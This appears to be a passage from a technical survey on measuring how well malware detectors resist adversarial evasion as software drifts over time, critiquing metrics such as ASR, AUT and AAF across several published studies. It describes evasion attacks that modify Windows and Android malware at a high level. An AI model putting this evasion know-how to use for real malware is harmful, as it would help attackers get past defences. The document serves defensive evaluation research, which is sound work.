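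Some of this variation could be chance. Among 5,000 benign programs, a true FPR of 0.1% would produce about 5 false alarms, so 2 or 3 would not be surprising. An FPR of 0.62% would mean 31 false alarms, which is far too many to be chance. Monthly retraining helped, but the retrained detector still had an FPR of 0.34% in January.

A change in the kind of benign software can do much more damage. Canale trained MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, without any benign programs built with Microsoft's MSVC compiler. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 0.09% of benign programs built with tools represented in the training data and 29.9% of those built with MSVC. At any threshold that kept the FPR on MSVC programs to 1% or less, MalConv detected no malware, which left no samples for computing an ASR. A LightGBM classifier that used structural features of the files still had a TPR of 0.992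 at an FPR of 0.1%.

The tuning experiments of Kan and colleagues contain a similar case on Android. They chose a training set of 95% malware to maximise recall while keeping the FPR within 5% in a validation period at the end of 2014. Over the next four years, Drebin flagged 48,891 benign apps and DeepDrebin flagged 86,487. The test period had roughly 180,000 benign apps, so the FPRs were about 27% and 48%. Drift may not be the only cause of the increase, because they retrained the detectors on the full year after choosing the ratio.

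An evaluator can keep one threshold for the whole test or recalibrate it at the start of each period on the latest benign programs. A fixed threshold shows what happens if the defender makes no adjustments. Recalibration brings the FPR closer to its target, but it also changes the TPR and the ASR, even if the malware and the detector's scores stay the same. In both cases, the evaluator needs to report the achieved FPR for every period next to the ASR. The evaluator should not set the threshold using benign programs from the period being tested, because the defender would not have had them yet.

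### Benign files without dates

MB-24+, the Windows dataset that Li and colleagues used, does not allow this measurement because its benign files have no collection dates. Its malware is dated, and between 27% and 50% of the families in each month did not appear in the previous one. The 16,000 benign files come from clean installations of Windows 8, 10 and 11 and from common applications. Without dates for these files, Li and colleagues treat benign software as stable. They assign half of the files to the older period and split the other half between training and testing for the newer one.

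The benign files in the December test are thus not software from December. An FPR measured on them would show how well the threshold carries over to other files from the same collection, but not whether benign programs had changed since the spring. The study measures how drift in malware alone affects the detectors. If benign software also drifted, the detectors' real FPRs could have moved away from their targets by different amounts.

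The size of the calibration set adds further uncertainty. Li and colleagues set each detector's threshold on benign files from the older period's test set. That period has 8,000 benign files, so an FPR of 0.5% means at most 40 false positives, and by Berlin's rule the true rate could differ from 0.5% by about a third. If the test set held a quarter of the benign files, as it did for malware, 0.5% would be only 10 files, and the true rate could be between about 0.2% and 0.8%.

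The dataset also has a higher share of malware than most estimates of a realistic share for Android, though the right share for Windows is uncertain. The paper's text gives about 0.3 malicious files per benign one for the newer period (23% malware), while a table in its appendix gives about 0.5 (33%). The discrepancy does not affect the ASR or the TPR at the chosen thresholds, but it would affect precision calculated from the test set.

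### Checking robustness gains at equal false positive rates

A hardened detector may have a lower ASR only because its threshold is looser. In the invented example above, moving from the strict threshold to the loose one cut the ASR from 60% to 40% without any hardening, but produced 15 times as many false alarms. A defence with the same figures would be no better than changing the threshold. Comparing detectors at the same FPR rules out this explanation.

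Li and colleagues make such a comparison, setting every detector's threshold for the same three FPRs with the same benign files. The table shows averages over the three thresholds and five months. MalGuise is an attack that modifies Windows programs. One hardened version was trained on attacked malware from the newer period only, and the other on attacked malware from both periods.

| Detector | TPR without an attack | ASR of MalGuise |
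|---|---|---|
| Not hardened | 70.3% | 12.9% |
| Hardened on newer malware | 70.0% | 5.1% |
| Hardened on older and newer malware | 31.3% | 3.2% |

The middle row is good evidence of a real gain, because the ASR falls by more than half while the TPR stays almost the same at nominally equal FPRs. The actual FPRs may differ, since Li and colleagues do not report the rates the detectors achieved in later months. They could have partly checked these rates by counting false alarms on the benign files reserved for the newer period. The detector in the bottom row is the weak one that kept the common malware sets small.

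*REPLICANT* provides weaker evidence on this point because it reports the performance lost on unmodified apps after adversarial training as a change in F1 rather than at a matched FPR. The table gives F1 (in percent) in the first test month and the ASR of the attack used for hardening.

| Detector | F1 before hardening | F1 after hardening | ASR after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 83.3 | 81.8 | 1.9% |
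| DeepDrebin | 79.4 | 80.1 | 7.2% |
| Drebin's linear classifier | 81.7 | 73.7 | 9.8% |
| SecSVM, a hardened linear classifier | 78.7 | 60.8 | 8.9% |
| Mean of all seven detectors | 80.4 | 74.8 | 9.9% |

A lower F1 can mean more false alarms, more missed malware or both. But over three years, the hardened detectors had a slightly higher average F1 than the originals, 29.5 compared with 26.7. The paper suggests that the evasions helped the detectors generalise to later malware. A looser boundary, which flags more samples as malware, would produce the same pattern. When a detector is new and catches most malware, the extra false alarms lower its F1. Once drift has caused it to miss most malware, the extra detections can raise F1 by more than the false alarms lower it.

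Looser boundaries probably don't explain most of the gain in robustness. The random forest and DeepDrebin became hard to evade with little or no loss of F1. The mean ASR also returned to 91.3% when the attacker could make changes that the defender had not trained against. A detector that had only become more likely to flag any app should have kept some of its resistance. The explanation is less certain for SecSVM, which lost 18 points of F1. Repeating the attack with the original and hardened detectors set to the same FPR on the same benign apps would show how much of SecSVM's improvement remains.

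## Measuring attack success on a detector that is never updated

Once the attacker, the malware and the threshold are fixed, an evaluator can vary the date. The simplest case is a detector that its owner trains once and never updates. It gives the same program the same score at every date, so any change in the results comes from the programs or the attack.

### Testing paired copies of the same malware

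Before testing, the evaluator freezes the detector's weights, feature list and threshold. For each later period, the evaluator runs every malicious program through the detector twice, once as collected and once after the attack. If the attack can't modify a program, the second run uses the original. The table shows invented results for 200 malicious programs in each of two periods.

| Result for the two copies | At release | Two years later |
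|---|---|---|
| Detector catches both | 120 | 50 |
| Detector catches only the unmodified copy | 60 | 50 |
| Detector catches only the modified copy | 2 | 10 |
| Detector misses both | 18 | 90 |

At release, the detector catches 180 of the unmodified programs, a true positive rate (TPR) of 90%. Two years later it catches 100, or 50%. The attack gets 60 of the 180 past the detector at release and 50 of the 100 two years later, so the attack success rate (ASR) rises from 33% to 50%. If attackers modify only the programs that the detector would otherwise catch, the detection rate under attack ($D$) falls from 60% to 25%.

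With both copies, the evaluator can split the total loss of detection into a part due to drift and a part due to the attack. If 0 marks the baseline period and $t$ a later one,

$$\text{TPR}_0 - D_t = (\text{TPR}_0 - \text{TPR}_t) + (\text{TPR}_t - D_t).$$

In the example, detection falls by 65 points, 40 from drift and 25 from the attack. An evaluator who tested only the modified copies would see detection fall from 61% to 30% and could not tell how much of that drop would have happened without an attacker.

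The evaluator also has to decide whether to freeze the attacker. A frozen attacker prepares once and uses the same surrogate, code fragments and strategy in every period, while a current attacker prepares again for each period with whatever is available by then. *Black-box Adversarial Example Attack towards FCG Based Android Malware Detection* (2023) points out that a frozen attack may weaken if it inserts functions from a fixed list, because the list goes out of date. The paper's own attack, BagAmmo, takes its functions from the malware itself, and it still performed well against MaMaDroid when the researchers split their apps by year.

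In *REPLICANT*, white-box attack policies fixed at the training period did not weaken noticeably with age, averaging an ASR of 99.9% against ordinary detectors over the following years. Against detectors hardened by adversarial training and never updated afterwards, the fixed policies averaged only 0.1%, but a policy trained afresh against the hardened detectors reached 9.9%. The fixed policies had presumably been trained on the detectors before hardening. A frozen attacker is therefore useful for isolating the effect of drift, but a claim that a hardened detector is robust also requires testing with an attacker trained against it.

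### Higher success rates, less malware left to hide

*REPLICANT* has the clearest results on how ASR changes as a detector ages. The researchers trained detectors on apps from 2021 or 2022 and attacked malware from the training year and each of the next three years. As in their main comparison, the attacker had a surrogate and up to twenty queries per app.

| Malware from | REPLICANT | Pierazzi and colleagues | AdvDroidZero | EvadeDroid | Random choice |
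|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training year | 70.0% | 53.4% | 49.7% | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| One year later | 78.7% | 65.0% | 61.0% | 56.4% | 58.9% |
| Two years later | 89.4% | 82.8% | 77.5% | 75.7% | 77.1% |
| Three years later | 95.4% | 91.9% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 87.6% |

Every attack succeeds more often as the detectors age. The ASR of random choice rises by 41 points, more than that of any other attack except EvadeDroid. REPLICANT's ASR rises by 25 points, so its lead over random choice shrinks from 24 points to 8. An attacker facing a three-year-old detector therefore hardly needs a strategy. The researchers kept most of their black-box experiments to one year after training because more drift would have raised the ASR of every attack.

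The attacker's surrogate had trained on the apps used for the training-year figures. This may have helped the attacks that use a surrogate. If so, their ASR rises by more than the table shows. The last row covers only detectors trained on 2021 apps, because the dataset has no malware from 2025. It is also based on few apps. The dataset has about 22,500 malicious apps over four years, and these detectors miss an average of 95% of those from 2024. If the malware is spread evenly over the years, such a detector catches around 280 apps from 2024, and the set that all the detectors catch is smaller.

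The shrinking sets also affect any figure for the whole test. The paper reports an ASR of 73.1% for REPLICANT over all test periods, but the unweighted mean of the four rates above is 83.4%. The overall figure is probably lower because most of the malware that every detector catches comes from the training year.

We can roughly estimate what $D$ would be if every malware author used REPLICANT by combining the ASRs with the TPRs of the detectors trained on 2021 apps. The estimate is rough because the ASRs are averaged over both training years and cover only malware that all the detectors catch.

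| Malware from | TPR without an attack | ASR | Lost to the attack | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64.4% | 70.0% | 45.1 points | 19.3% |
| 2022 | 36.2% | 78.7% | 28.5 points | 7.7% |
| 2023 | 13.4% | 89.4% | 12.0 points | 1.4% |
| 2024 | 5.0% | 95.4% | 4.8 points | 0.2% |

The attack costs the defender less each year even as its success rate climbs, because drift leaves it less malware to hide.

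### Averaging over time

Area under time (AUT) reduces a series of test periods to one number. If $P(X_k)$ is the value of a metric in period $k$ and there are $N$ periods, then

$$\text{AUT}(P, N) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{P(X_{k+1}) + P(X_k)}{2}.$$

The formula averages the metric's values in each pair of neighbouring periods, then averages those means. For REPLICANT's ASR in the three years after training, the means of the two pairs are 84.05% and 92.4%, so the AUT is 88.2%. The AUT of $D$ over the same years is 2.7%. A high AUT is bad for the defender when the metric is ASR and good when it is $D$, so an evaluator should always name the metric.

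An evaluator has to calculate $D$ in each period before averaging. For these years, multiplying the AUT of the TPR (17.0%) by one minus the AUT of the ASR gives 2.0% instead of the correct 2.7%, because TPR falls while ASR rises.

AUT also gives half weight to the first and last periods and ignores how many programs each period contains, so an ASR measured on 50 programs can count as much as one measured on 5,000. The formula assumes equally spaced periods, so a dataset with a missing year needs weights that reflect the gaps. Very different histories can also produce the same AUT. A detector whose $D$ falls from 60% to 40% to 20% has an AUT of 40%, as does one whose $D$ stays at 40%, but the first is much less useful by the end. The evaluator should publish the value for each period next to the AUT.

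### Measuring change from a baseline

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift*, published in May 2026, compares each later year with a baseline from the training year. It uses accuracy under attack ($AA$), the share of attacked test apps that the detector still classifies correctly. For a detector with baseline period 0 and later period $t$, the paper defines three measures:

$$\text{RobustDrop}_t = AA_0 - AA_t$$

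$$\Delta\text{ASR}_t = \text{ASR}_t - \text{ASR}_0$$

$$\text{AAF}_t = \frac{\text{ASR}_t}{\text{ASR}_0 + \varepsilon}$$

AAF stands for adversarial amplification factor, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An AAF of 2 means the attack succeeds about twice as often as at the baseline.

The ratio is unreliable when the baseline ASR is near zero. If an attack succeeds on 1 program in 1,000 at the baseline and on 4 in 1,000 later, the AAF is 4, although the attack succeeds on only three more programs in 1,000. If it succeeds on none at the baseline, the AAF depends almost entirely on $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the same 4 later evasions would give an AAF of 4,000. The paper warns about this and interprets AAF together with the other two measures.

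AAF also has a problem when the baseline ASR is high. ASR can't exceed 100%, so a baseline of 70% limits the AAF to 1.43. REPLICANT's AAF after three years is 1.36, which looks small but is close to that maximum. Random choice has a lower baseline, and its AAF is 1.90. The change in ASR, 25 percentage points for REPLICANT and 41 for random choice, is easier to interpret.

RobustDrop mixes the effect of the attack with ordinary decay. If the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one, then $AA = \text{Acc} \times (1 - \text{ASR})$, where Acc is the accuracy on unmodified programs. RobustDrop then splits into two parts:

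$$\text{RobustDrop}_t = (\text{Acc}_0 - \text{Acc}_t)(1 - \text{ASR}_0) + \text{Acc}_t \times \Delta\text{ASR}_t.$$

The part before the plus sign is the loss that drift would cause if the attack worked exactly as well as before. The rest comes from a change in the attack's success rate. If accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.75 and the ASR stays at 20%, $AA$ falls from 0.76 to 0.60. RobustDrop is then 0.16, even though the detector is no easier to fool.

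The choice of baseline also affects how large the change looks. The paper uses a random sample of held-out apps from the training year. Like cross-validation, such a split tends to overstate the detector's performance, which makes every later drop look bigger. The first period after training would be a stricter baseline. REPLICANT's ASR would rise by 17 points instead of 25 if the baseline were the year after training.

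### Twelve years of Android apps

The same paper covers a much longer period than *REPLICANT*. The researchers divided the KronoDroid apps from 2008 to 2020 by year and represented each app by 166 static features (permissions and intents) or 288 dynamic ones (counts of requests to the operating system). They did this separately for apps run on emulators and on real devices. For each training year, they trained seven classifiers, including random forests and several kinds of neural network, and tested them without updates on apps from later years. They trained the attacker's surrogate on the same apps as the target. The main results come from FGSM, the attack whose changes survived the projection check.

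Accuracy under attack fell as the gap between training and testing grew. The table gives the rank correlation between the gap in years and RobustDrop, where 1 means RobustDrop always rises with the gap.

| App data | Features | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator | Static | 0.758 | 0.003 |
| Emulator | Dynamic | 0.681 | 0.010 |
| Real device | Static | 0.692 | 0.009 |
| Real device | Dynamic | 0.560 | 0.046 |

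RobustDrop can be large even when the attack almost never works, so these correlations are not strong evidence that age makes detectors easier to attack. With dynamic features, the attack changed at most 0.3% of the correct predictions in later years, yet RobustDrop still averaged 0.180 on the emulator and 0.169 on real devices. Almost all of that drop must come from lost accuracy on unmodified apps, so the correlation of 0.681 reflects the decay of the detector's accuracy over time.

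The p-values match what 13 data points would give, which suggests the correlation uses one median for each gap from 0 to 12 years. If so, the zero-year point has a RobustDrop of zero by definition, and the twelve-year point comes from a single pair of years, 2008 and 2020. Gaps of ten years or more also require a detector trained in 2008, 2009 or 2010, so the correlation can't separate the effect of age from anything unusual about those years. Comparing gaps within each training year would help separate them.

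With static features, the attack succeeds often enough for AAF to be meaningful. The median AAF is 1.015 on the emulator and 0.999 on real devices, so the attack typically succeeded about as often on later apps as on apps from the training year. Some detectors, mostly those trained on early years, did become easier to fool, and the paper therefore describes the rise in ASR as dependent on the configuration.

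The median AAFs for dynamic features are 0.223 and 0.169. These values are very weak evidence that drift protects detectors from attack, because the ASRs are so low.

### When retraining raises the success rate

The researchers also tested three ways of retraining, which help to show what the metrics respond to. One adds each year's apps to all the earlier ones. Another draws a smaller sample from the same history, to check whether any benefit comes only from having more data. The last uses only the three most recent years. These are the averages for static features:

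| App data | Training apps | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | ASR | RobustDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator | One year, no updates | 0.807 | 0.498 | 0.222 | 0.105 |
| Emulator | All earlier years | 0.827 | 0.563 | 0.256 | 0.036 |
| Emulator | Sample of all earlier years | 0.805 | 0.539 | 0.288 | 0.068 |
| Emulator | Last three years | 0.807 | 0.508 | 0.298 | 0.105 |
| Real device | One year, no updates | 0.861 | 0.596 | 0.182 | 0.096 |
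| Real device | All earlier years | 0.874 | 0.615 | 0.236 | 0.014 |
| Real device | Sample of all earlier years | 0.865 | 0.642 | 0.188 | 0.036 |
| Real device | Last three years | 0.860 | 0.530 | 0.278 | 0.068 |

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* concludes that cumulative retraining reduces attack success compared with never updating the detector, but its own figures contradict this. On the emulator, the ASR rises from 0.222 to 0.256. The ASR is higher than without updates in all six retrained rows here and in all six for dynamic features. The median AAF for static features also rises with cumulative retraining, to 1.812 on the emulator and 1.314 on real devices. Accuracy under attack does improve in five of the six rows for static features.

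One possible reason for the higher ASR is that the surrogate trains on the same apps as the detector. Retraining the detector therefore also gives the attacker a better surrogate, and more of the altered apps may transfer to the detector. An evaluator could test this by retraining the detector but keeping the old surrogate.

Accuracy under attack and ASR can rise together if a retrained detector classifies more unmodified apps correctly, but the gain in accuracy here is too small to explain both increases. An accuracy of 0.807 and an ASR of 0.222 imply an accuracy under attack of at least 0.628 on any single test set, but the table gives 0.498. The columns therefore can't be plain averages over the same apps, and may summarise different combinations of years and classifiers. The training set sizes also suggest this. On the emulator, the smaller historical samples average 3,668 apps, although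 they are meant to match the single-year sets, which average 2,220. The exact size of any benefit from retraining is therefore uncertain.

Another weakness of RobustDrop is that it can improve while accuracy under attack falls. In the last row for real devices, training on the last three years lowers accuracy under attack from 0.596 to 0.530 but improves RobustDrop from 0.096 to 0.068. This is probably because the baseline, which is the sum of the two columns, also falls from about 0.69 to 0.60, so the detector has less accuracy to lose.

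With dynamic features, cumulative retraining made every measure worse. On the emulator, accuracy fell from 0.743 to 0.605, accuracy under attack fell from 0.728 to 0.572, and the ASR rose from 0.003 to 0.031. The researchers suggest that old apps can dilute what a detector learns about recent ones. But training on only the last three years of data raised accuracy only to 0.634, so old data can't be the whole explanation.

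### Attackers who do not know that the detector has aged

A real attacker may not know that drift has weakened a detector, and may modify malware that would have evaded it anyway. Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024), in *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift*, studied such "blind" attackers in network intrusion detection, where a classifier looks for malicious traffic instead of malicious programs. They took several years of recorded traffic from an organisation with more than 300 hosts and altered the malicious packets in ways a real attacker could. They then compared how a total of 48 detectors handled the altered and unaltered traffic in two case studies, one spanning 8 days and the other 4 years.

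The alterations generally lowered the detection rate under drift, but some of them backfired. The paired design can reveal this, but an ASR can't.

An old detector misses more malware, so a blind attacker has more chances to expose programs that would have evaded it unmodified. Suppose an old detector catches 10 of 100 malicious programs. The attacker modifies all 100, which gets 8 of the 10 past the detector but exposes 12 of the 90 it would have missed. The ASR is 80%, yet the detector now catches 14 programs instead of 10. Apruzzese and colleagues call the subject an open problem, and because software differs from traffic, attacks on malware detectors may backfire at a different rate. Evaluators can check for backfiring by reporting how many programs the detector catches only after modification.

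### Why the studies disagree

*REPLICANT* finds that the ASR rises every year, while *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* finds no typical change for static features over a much longer period. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

The attacks differ greatly in strength. REPLICANT's attacker can apply dozens of code fragments and has up to twenty tries. The KronoDroid attacker changes at most nine static features and gets one try, based on a simple surrogate. Skill in choosing changes probably doesn't explain the difference in results, since random choice shows the second-steepest rise in *REPLICANT*. The number of tries and the size of the changes could matter a lot. If most malware needs many more than nine changes to evade detection, drift can bring it closer to the threshold without producing many more evasions. Running the KronoDroid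 attack with larger budgets would show whether a rise appears.

The studies also seem to count different programs. *REPLICANT* attacks only malware. The KronoDroid study defines ASR over all correct predictions, which appears to include benign apps that the attack pushes towards a malware verdict. No real attacker has much reason to do that, and it can hide a rise in ASR among malware. An invented example with 100 malicious and 100 benign apps shows how:

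| | Baseline | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classified correctly, then flipped | 95, then 19 (20%) | 50, then 20 (40%) |
| Benign apps classified correctly, then flipped | 95, then 19 (20%) | 95, then 9 (9%) |
| Both classes together | 190, then 38 (20%) | 145, then 29 (20%) |

The attack succeeds twice as often on malware, but the combined ASR doesn't change and the AAF is 1. This could easily happen if drift makes all apps look more benign to the detector. Malware would then move towards the threshold and benign apps away from it. As the detector misses more malware, benign apps also make up more of the combined ASR's denominator.

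A combined ASR also depends on the class ratio, which varies from year to year in KronoDroid, so it can change even if the rate for each class stays the same. The larger share of malware in KronoDroid's training data may also make malware scores start further above the threshold than in *REPLICANT*, where only 10% of apps are malicious. Publishing separate results for the two classes would show how much of the disagreement comes from how ASR is calculated.

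Selection is harder to correct for because drift changes which malware each study counts. If selection had mainly left the most obvious malware, the ASR in *REPLICANT* should have fallen. It rose instead, so this effect was either weak or outweighed by something else.

### Does drift move malware closer to the boundary?

The KronoDroid study suggests that later malware might lie closer to the boundary between the classes, but the researchers did not measure any distances. Alam and colleagues found low confidence on malware, which fits this idea but doesn't show what happens to the malware that an ageing detector still catches.

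The published results of *REPLICANT* allow a rough test. Suppose that malware scores follow a bell curve, that drift slides the whole curve down, and that the attack lowers every score by the same amount $e$ each year. Let $m_t$ be the distance from the threshold up to the average malware score, in standard deviations, and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative normal distribution. Then

$$\text{TPR}_t = \Phi(m_t), \qquad \text{ASR}_t = 1 - \frac{\Phi(m_t - e)}{\Phi(m_t)}.$$

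Fitting $e$ to the ASR in the training year gives 1.24 standard deviations for REPLICANT and 0.76 for random choice. With $e$ fixed at these values, the TPR alone predicts the ASR in each later year.

| Malware from | REPLICANT, predicted | REPLICANT, measured | Random choice, predicted | Random choice, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year later | 84.5% | 78.7% | 63.5% | 58.9% |
| Two years later | 92.9% | 89.4% | 77.2% | 77.1% |
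| Three years later | 96.0% | 95.4% | 84.0% | 87.6% |

The predictions are within 6 points of the measured rates, which is close for a crude model. A steady decline in scores is enough to explain the rise in ASR, without assuming that each change affects old detectors more strongly. If drift had instead made the detector miss some malware families entirely and left the scores of the others unchanged, the ASR would have stayed near 70% for REPLICANT and 46% for random choice.

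The fit is suggestive but not conclusive. The TPRs and ASRs come from somewhat different sets of detectors and malware, and other causes could produce a similar rise. For example, the attack might lower the scores of newer malware by more, or the families that remain detectable might be easier to disguise.

Paired copies make a direct test possible. For each malicious program $z$ that the detector catches, the evaluator records its margin above the threshold $\tau$ and the amount by which the attack lowers its score:

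$$m(z) = f(z) - \tau, \qquad e(z) = f(z) - f(T(z)).$$

A program evades detection when $e(z) > m(z)$. The evaluator should apply the same set of edits $T$ to every program, because an attack that stops as soon as it succeeds makes $e(z)$ look small for programs that start near the threshold. If the detector outputs probabilities, it is better to use the raw score from before conversion to a probability, because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1.

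If the margins shrink from year to year while the score reductions stay the same, drift is bringing malware closer to the boundary. If the margins hold steady and the reductions grow, the detector has become more sensitive to the edits. Both could happen together, so the evaluator should also compare old and new malware with equal margins, preferably within the same families. Equal ASRs would suggest that smaller margins explain the rise, while a higher ASR for the newer malware would mean that they can't explain all of it.

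## Measuring attack success on a detector that is updated

Most defenders retrain their detector as new malware arrives, so the detector, its threshold and the malware all change from one period to the next, and the attacker may change too. The attack success rate (ASR) then depends on the order of these changes.

### The order of events in each period

For a detector with monthly updates, the evaluator repeats six steps. In month $t$:

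1. Collect the programs that appear during the month.
2. Choose some of them for labelling, within a fixed budget.
3. Update the detector with the new labels, which gives a version $f_t$.
4. Set a threshold $\tau_t$ for this version, using benign programs from month $t$ or earlier that it did not train on.
5. Prepare the attack $T_t$ against $f_t$, using only material that exists by then.
6. Test $f_t$ on the malware of month $t+1$, with and without the attack.

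If $M_{t+1}$ is the malware of the following month, the ASR is

$$\text{ASR}_{t+1} = \frac{\left|\{z \in M_{t+1} : f_t(z) \geq \tau_t \text{ and } f_t(T_t(z)) < \tau_t\}\right|}{\left|\{z \in M_{t+1} : f_t(z) \geq \tau_t\}\right|}.$$

An evaluator who changes the order measures something else.

| Change to the order | Effect |
|---|---|
| Test on month $t$ after updating with labels from month $t$ | The detector has trained on close relatives of the test malware, so its true positive rate (TPR) is too high. |
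| Keep the old threshold after the update | The false positive rate (FPR) moves, and the ASR moves with it. |
| Prepare the attack before the update and test it afterwards | The ASR shows how well an old attack survives, which may be far below what a new attack would achieve. |
| Harden the detector with evasions built from month $t+1$ | The defender trains on malware that did not exist yet. |

Real updates also take time. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (August 2026), Yang, Lie and Papernot skip a month between the end of the training data and the test month because they assume the defender needs that month to retrain. The six steps above assume an instant update, so they slightly favour the defender.

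The labelling budget matters as much as the dates. *REPLICANT* allows 400 labels a month, about 9% of an average month's apps in its dataset, and selects the apps with the least certain predictions. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino allow 500 and select the apps at random. With fewer labels, the threshold needed for a low FPR came close to the maximum score, and the detector was no longer usable. Evasions that a defender builds for hardening need no extra labels, because the defender already knows that the original program is malware. But the defender may build them only from malware labelled within the budget.

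Both studies update their detectors on unmodified new programs and attack only the test malware. In practice, malware that evaded detection last month would be among the programs collected this month, and some of it would reach the training set. An evaluator could simulate this by modifying a share of the incoming malware before the labelling step. The result would probably depend on how far the attack moves the malware past the detection threshold. A defender who labels the programs the detector is least certain about might well pick one that barely evades detection, but would pass over one that looks thoroughly benign.

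### Fixed and adapting attackers

When the detector is updated, a frozen attacker keeps using the attack prepared for the first version, while an adapting attacker prepares the attack again after each update. Some attacks adapt automatically. MalGuise, for example, queries the current detector while it searches for changes to each program. An attack that applies a strategy learned in advance stays frozen until the attacker retrains it.

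If a fixed attacker still succeeds after an update, the update has done little for robustness, and an attacker who adapts should do at least as well. A high success rate from a fixed attacker is therefore strong evidence that the updated detector is vulnerable. A low rate is only weak evidence of robustness, because a new attack might still work where the old one failed.

Testing both attackers against the same version of the detector shows how much the attacker gains by preparing again:

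$$\text{gain from adapting} = \text{ASR}(T_t, f_t) - \text{ASR}(T_0, f_t).$$

If the gain from adapting is large, the detector's apparent robustness depends on attackers being slow to respond. The evaluator should state which parts of the attack the adapting attacker updates. For example, an attacker might train a new surrogate but keep the old strategy, or keep the surrogate and run a new search for each program.

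### Five ways of maintaining a detector

*REPLICANT* compares five ways of maintaining Android detectors for up to three years after they are trained on apps from 2021 or 2022. All the attackers are fixed and use strategies from the training period, each in a white-box and a black-box version. The F1 scores and ASRs are percentages averaged over time.

| What the defender does | F1 on unmodified apps | White-box ASR | Black-box ASR |
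|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.7 | 99.9 | 93.9 |
| Active learning every month | 49.8 | 98.2 | 88.5 |
| Adversarial training once, at the start | 29.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Adversarial training once, then active learning every month | 47.9 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| Active learning and adversarial training every month | 49.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Active learning nearly doubled the average F1 but lowered the white-box ASR by less than two points. Since the attacker didn't adapt to the updates, this is convincing evidence that ordinary updates don't make a detector robust. Training on new malware helped the detectors recognise new malware, but the changes that had fooled the first version still fooled later ones.

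The fourth row shows that updates can also reduce robustness. The detectors began with the same hardening as those in the third row, but with monthly updates on unmodified apps, the ASR averaged 19.4% instead of 0.1%. If the ASR had climbed steadily from near zero, it would have finished at about 39%. The experiment doesn't show why the hardening weakened. The new benign apps may have contained some of the same code that attackers borrow, so that each update made that code look slightly more harmless again.

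In the last row, the defender runs one round of adversarial training each month on newly collected malware and adds the resulting evasions to the update. This kept the F1 within a point of the F1 from active learning alone and the ASR below 1%. But an F1 of 49.0 means that the lower of precision and TPR averaged less than 50%, so these detectors still missed a lot of malware, raised many false alarms, or both.

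The near-zero ASRs don't apply to an attacker who trains a new strategy after the detector is updated. "White-box" here describes the attacker's access while preparing the attack, not access to the updated detector. Even against the detectors in the third row, a newly trained strategy reached an ASR of 9.9%. *REPLICANT* reports no such test for the detectors in the last row, so their ASR against an adapting attacker could be anywhere above 0.6%. The defender had also trained against every change available to the attacker, which earlier experiments in the same paper found to matter a great deal.

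The missing test would need little new tooling, because the defender in the last row already trains a new white-box attack against the current detector every month. The evaluator could run that attack on the next month's malware before the defender updates the detector, then train another attack against the updated version. The first run would give the ASR for an attacker who acts just before an update, and the second would give the ASR for one who responds to it.

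F1 is also a poor metric to report alongside ASR in this table, because calculating the detection rate under attack ($D$) requires the TPR, and two detectors with the same F1 can have very different TPRs. An updated detector catches more malware than an outdated one, so if their ASRs were equal, the updated one would have the higher $D$.

### A Windows detector adapted every month

Li and colleagues tested an adapting attacker. Their detector, AdvDA, turns each Windows program into an image and classifies it with a neural network. To cope with drift, it trains on many older labelled programs and a few newer ones, and learns features that look alike in both groups. A second network tries to tell old programs from new ones by these features, and the first network learns to prevent it. (The method is called adversarial domain adaptation, but "adversarial" here refers to this contest between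 two networks, not to an evasion attack.) The training minimises

$$L_{\text{old}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{new}} + \lambda_2\,\Omega,$$

where $L_{\text{old}}$ and $L_{\text{new}}$ are the classification errors on older and newer programs, and $\Omega$ is larger when the second network can separate the two groups more easily. Li and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 0.5 and $\lambda_2$ to 0.02.

The older malware comes from March to May 2024 and stays the same in every update. The first update adds 500 labelled programs from July, and the test uses August's malware. The next update replaces the July programs with 500 from August, and the test uses September's malware. This continues until the test reaches December, which gives five test months. Li and colleagues report results for each month at false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

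Li and colleagues used two attacks and reran both on every version of the detector. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a white-box feature-space attack that may change every pixel of the image by a small amount, here at most 2 or 8 on a scale of 255. MalGuise is a problem-space attack that has access to the detector's score and edits the program itself, rerouting some function calls and adding instructions that have no effect.

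Six of the nine configurations use DART, an existing method for making adapted networks robust. DART trains on PGD-modified images of the newer programs. It either leaves the older programs unchanged, modifies them to cause errors, or modifies them to shift the network's predictions. Two more configurations train on malware modified by MalGuise. The table gives averages over the five months and three FPRs, using the stronger version of PGD.

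| Defence | PGD limit in training | ASR of PGD | ASR of MalGuise | TPR without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| DART, older programs left alone | 2 | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% |
| DART, older programs modified to cause errors | 2 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| DART, older programs modified to shift predictions | 2 | 86.7% | 11.6% | 69.0% |
| DART, older programs left alone | 8 | 79.5% | 14.1% | 58.8% |
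| DART, older programs modified to cause errors | 8 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| DART, older programs modified to shift predictions | 8 | 15.6% | 14.8% | 60.1% |
| MalGuise on newer malware | – | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise on older and newer malware | – | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Defences against PGD worked only against changes no larger than those used in training. With a limit of 2 in both training and testing, DART cut the ASR from 100% to 3.2% when it modified older programs to cause errors. When the attacker's limit was raised to 8, the ASR against the same detector was 75.9%. Training with the higher limit reduced the ASR to 12.1% but also lowered the TPR by 13 points.

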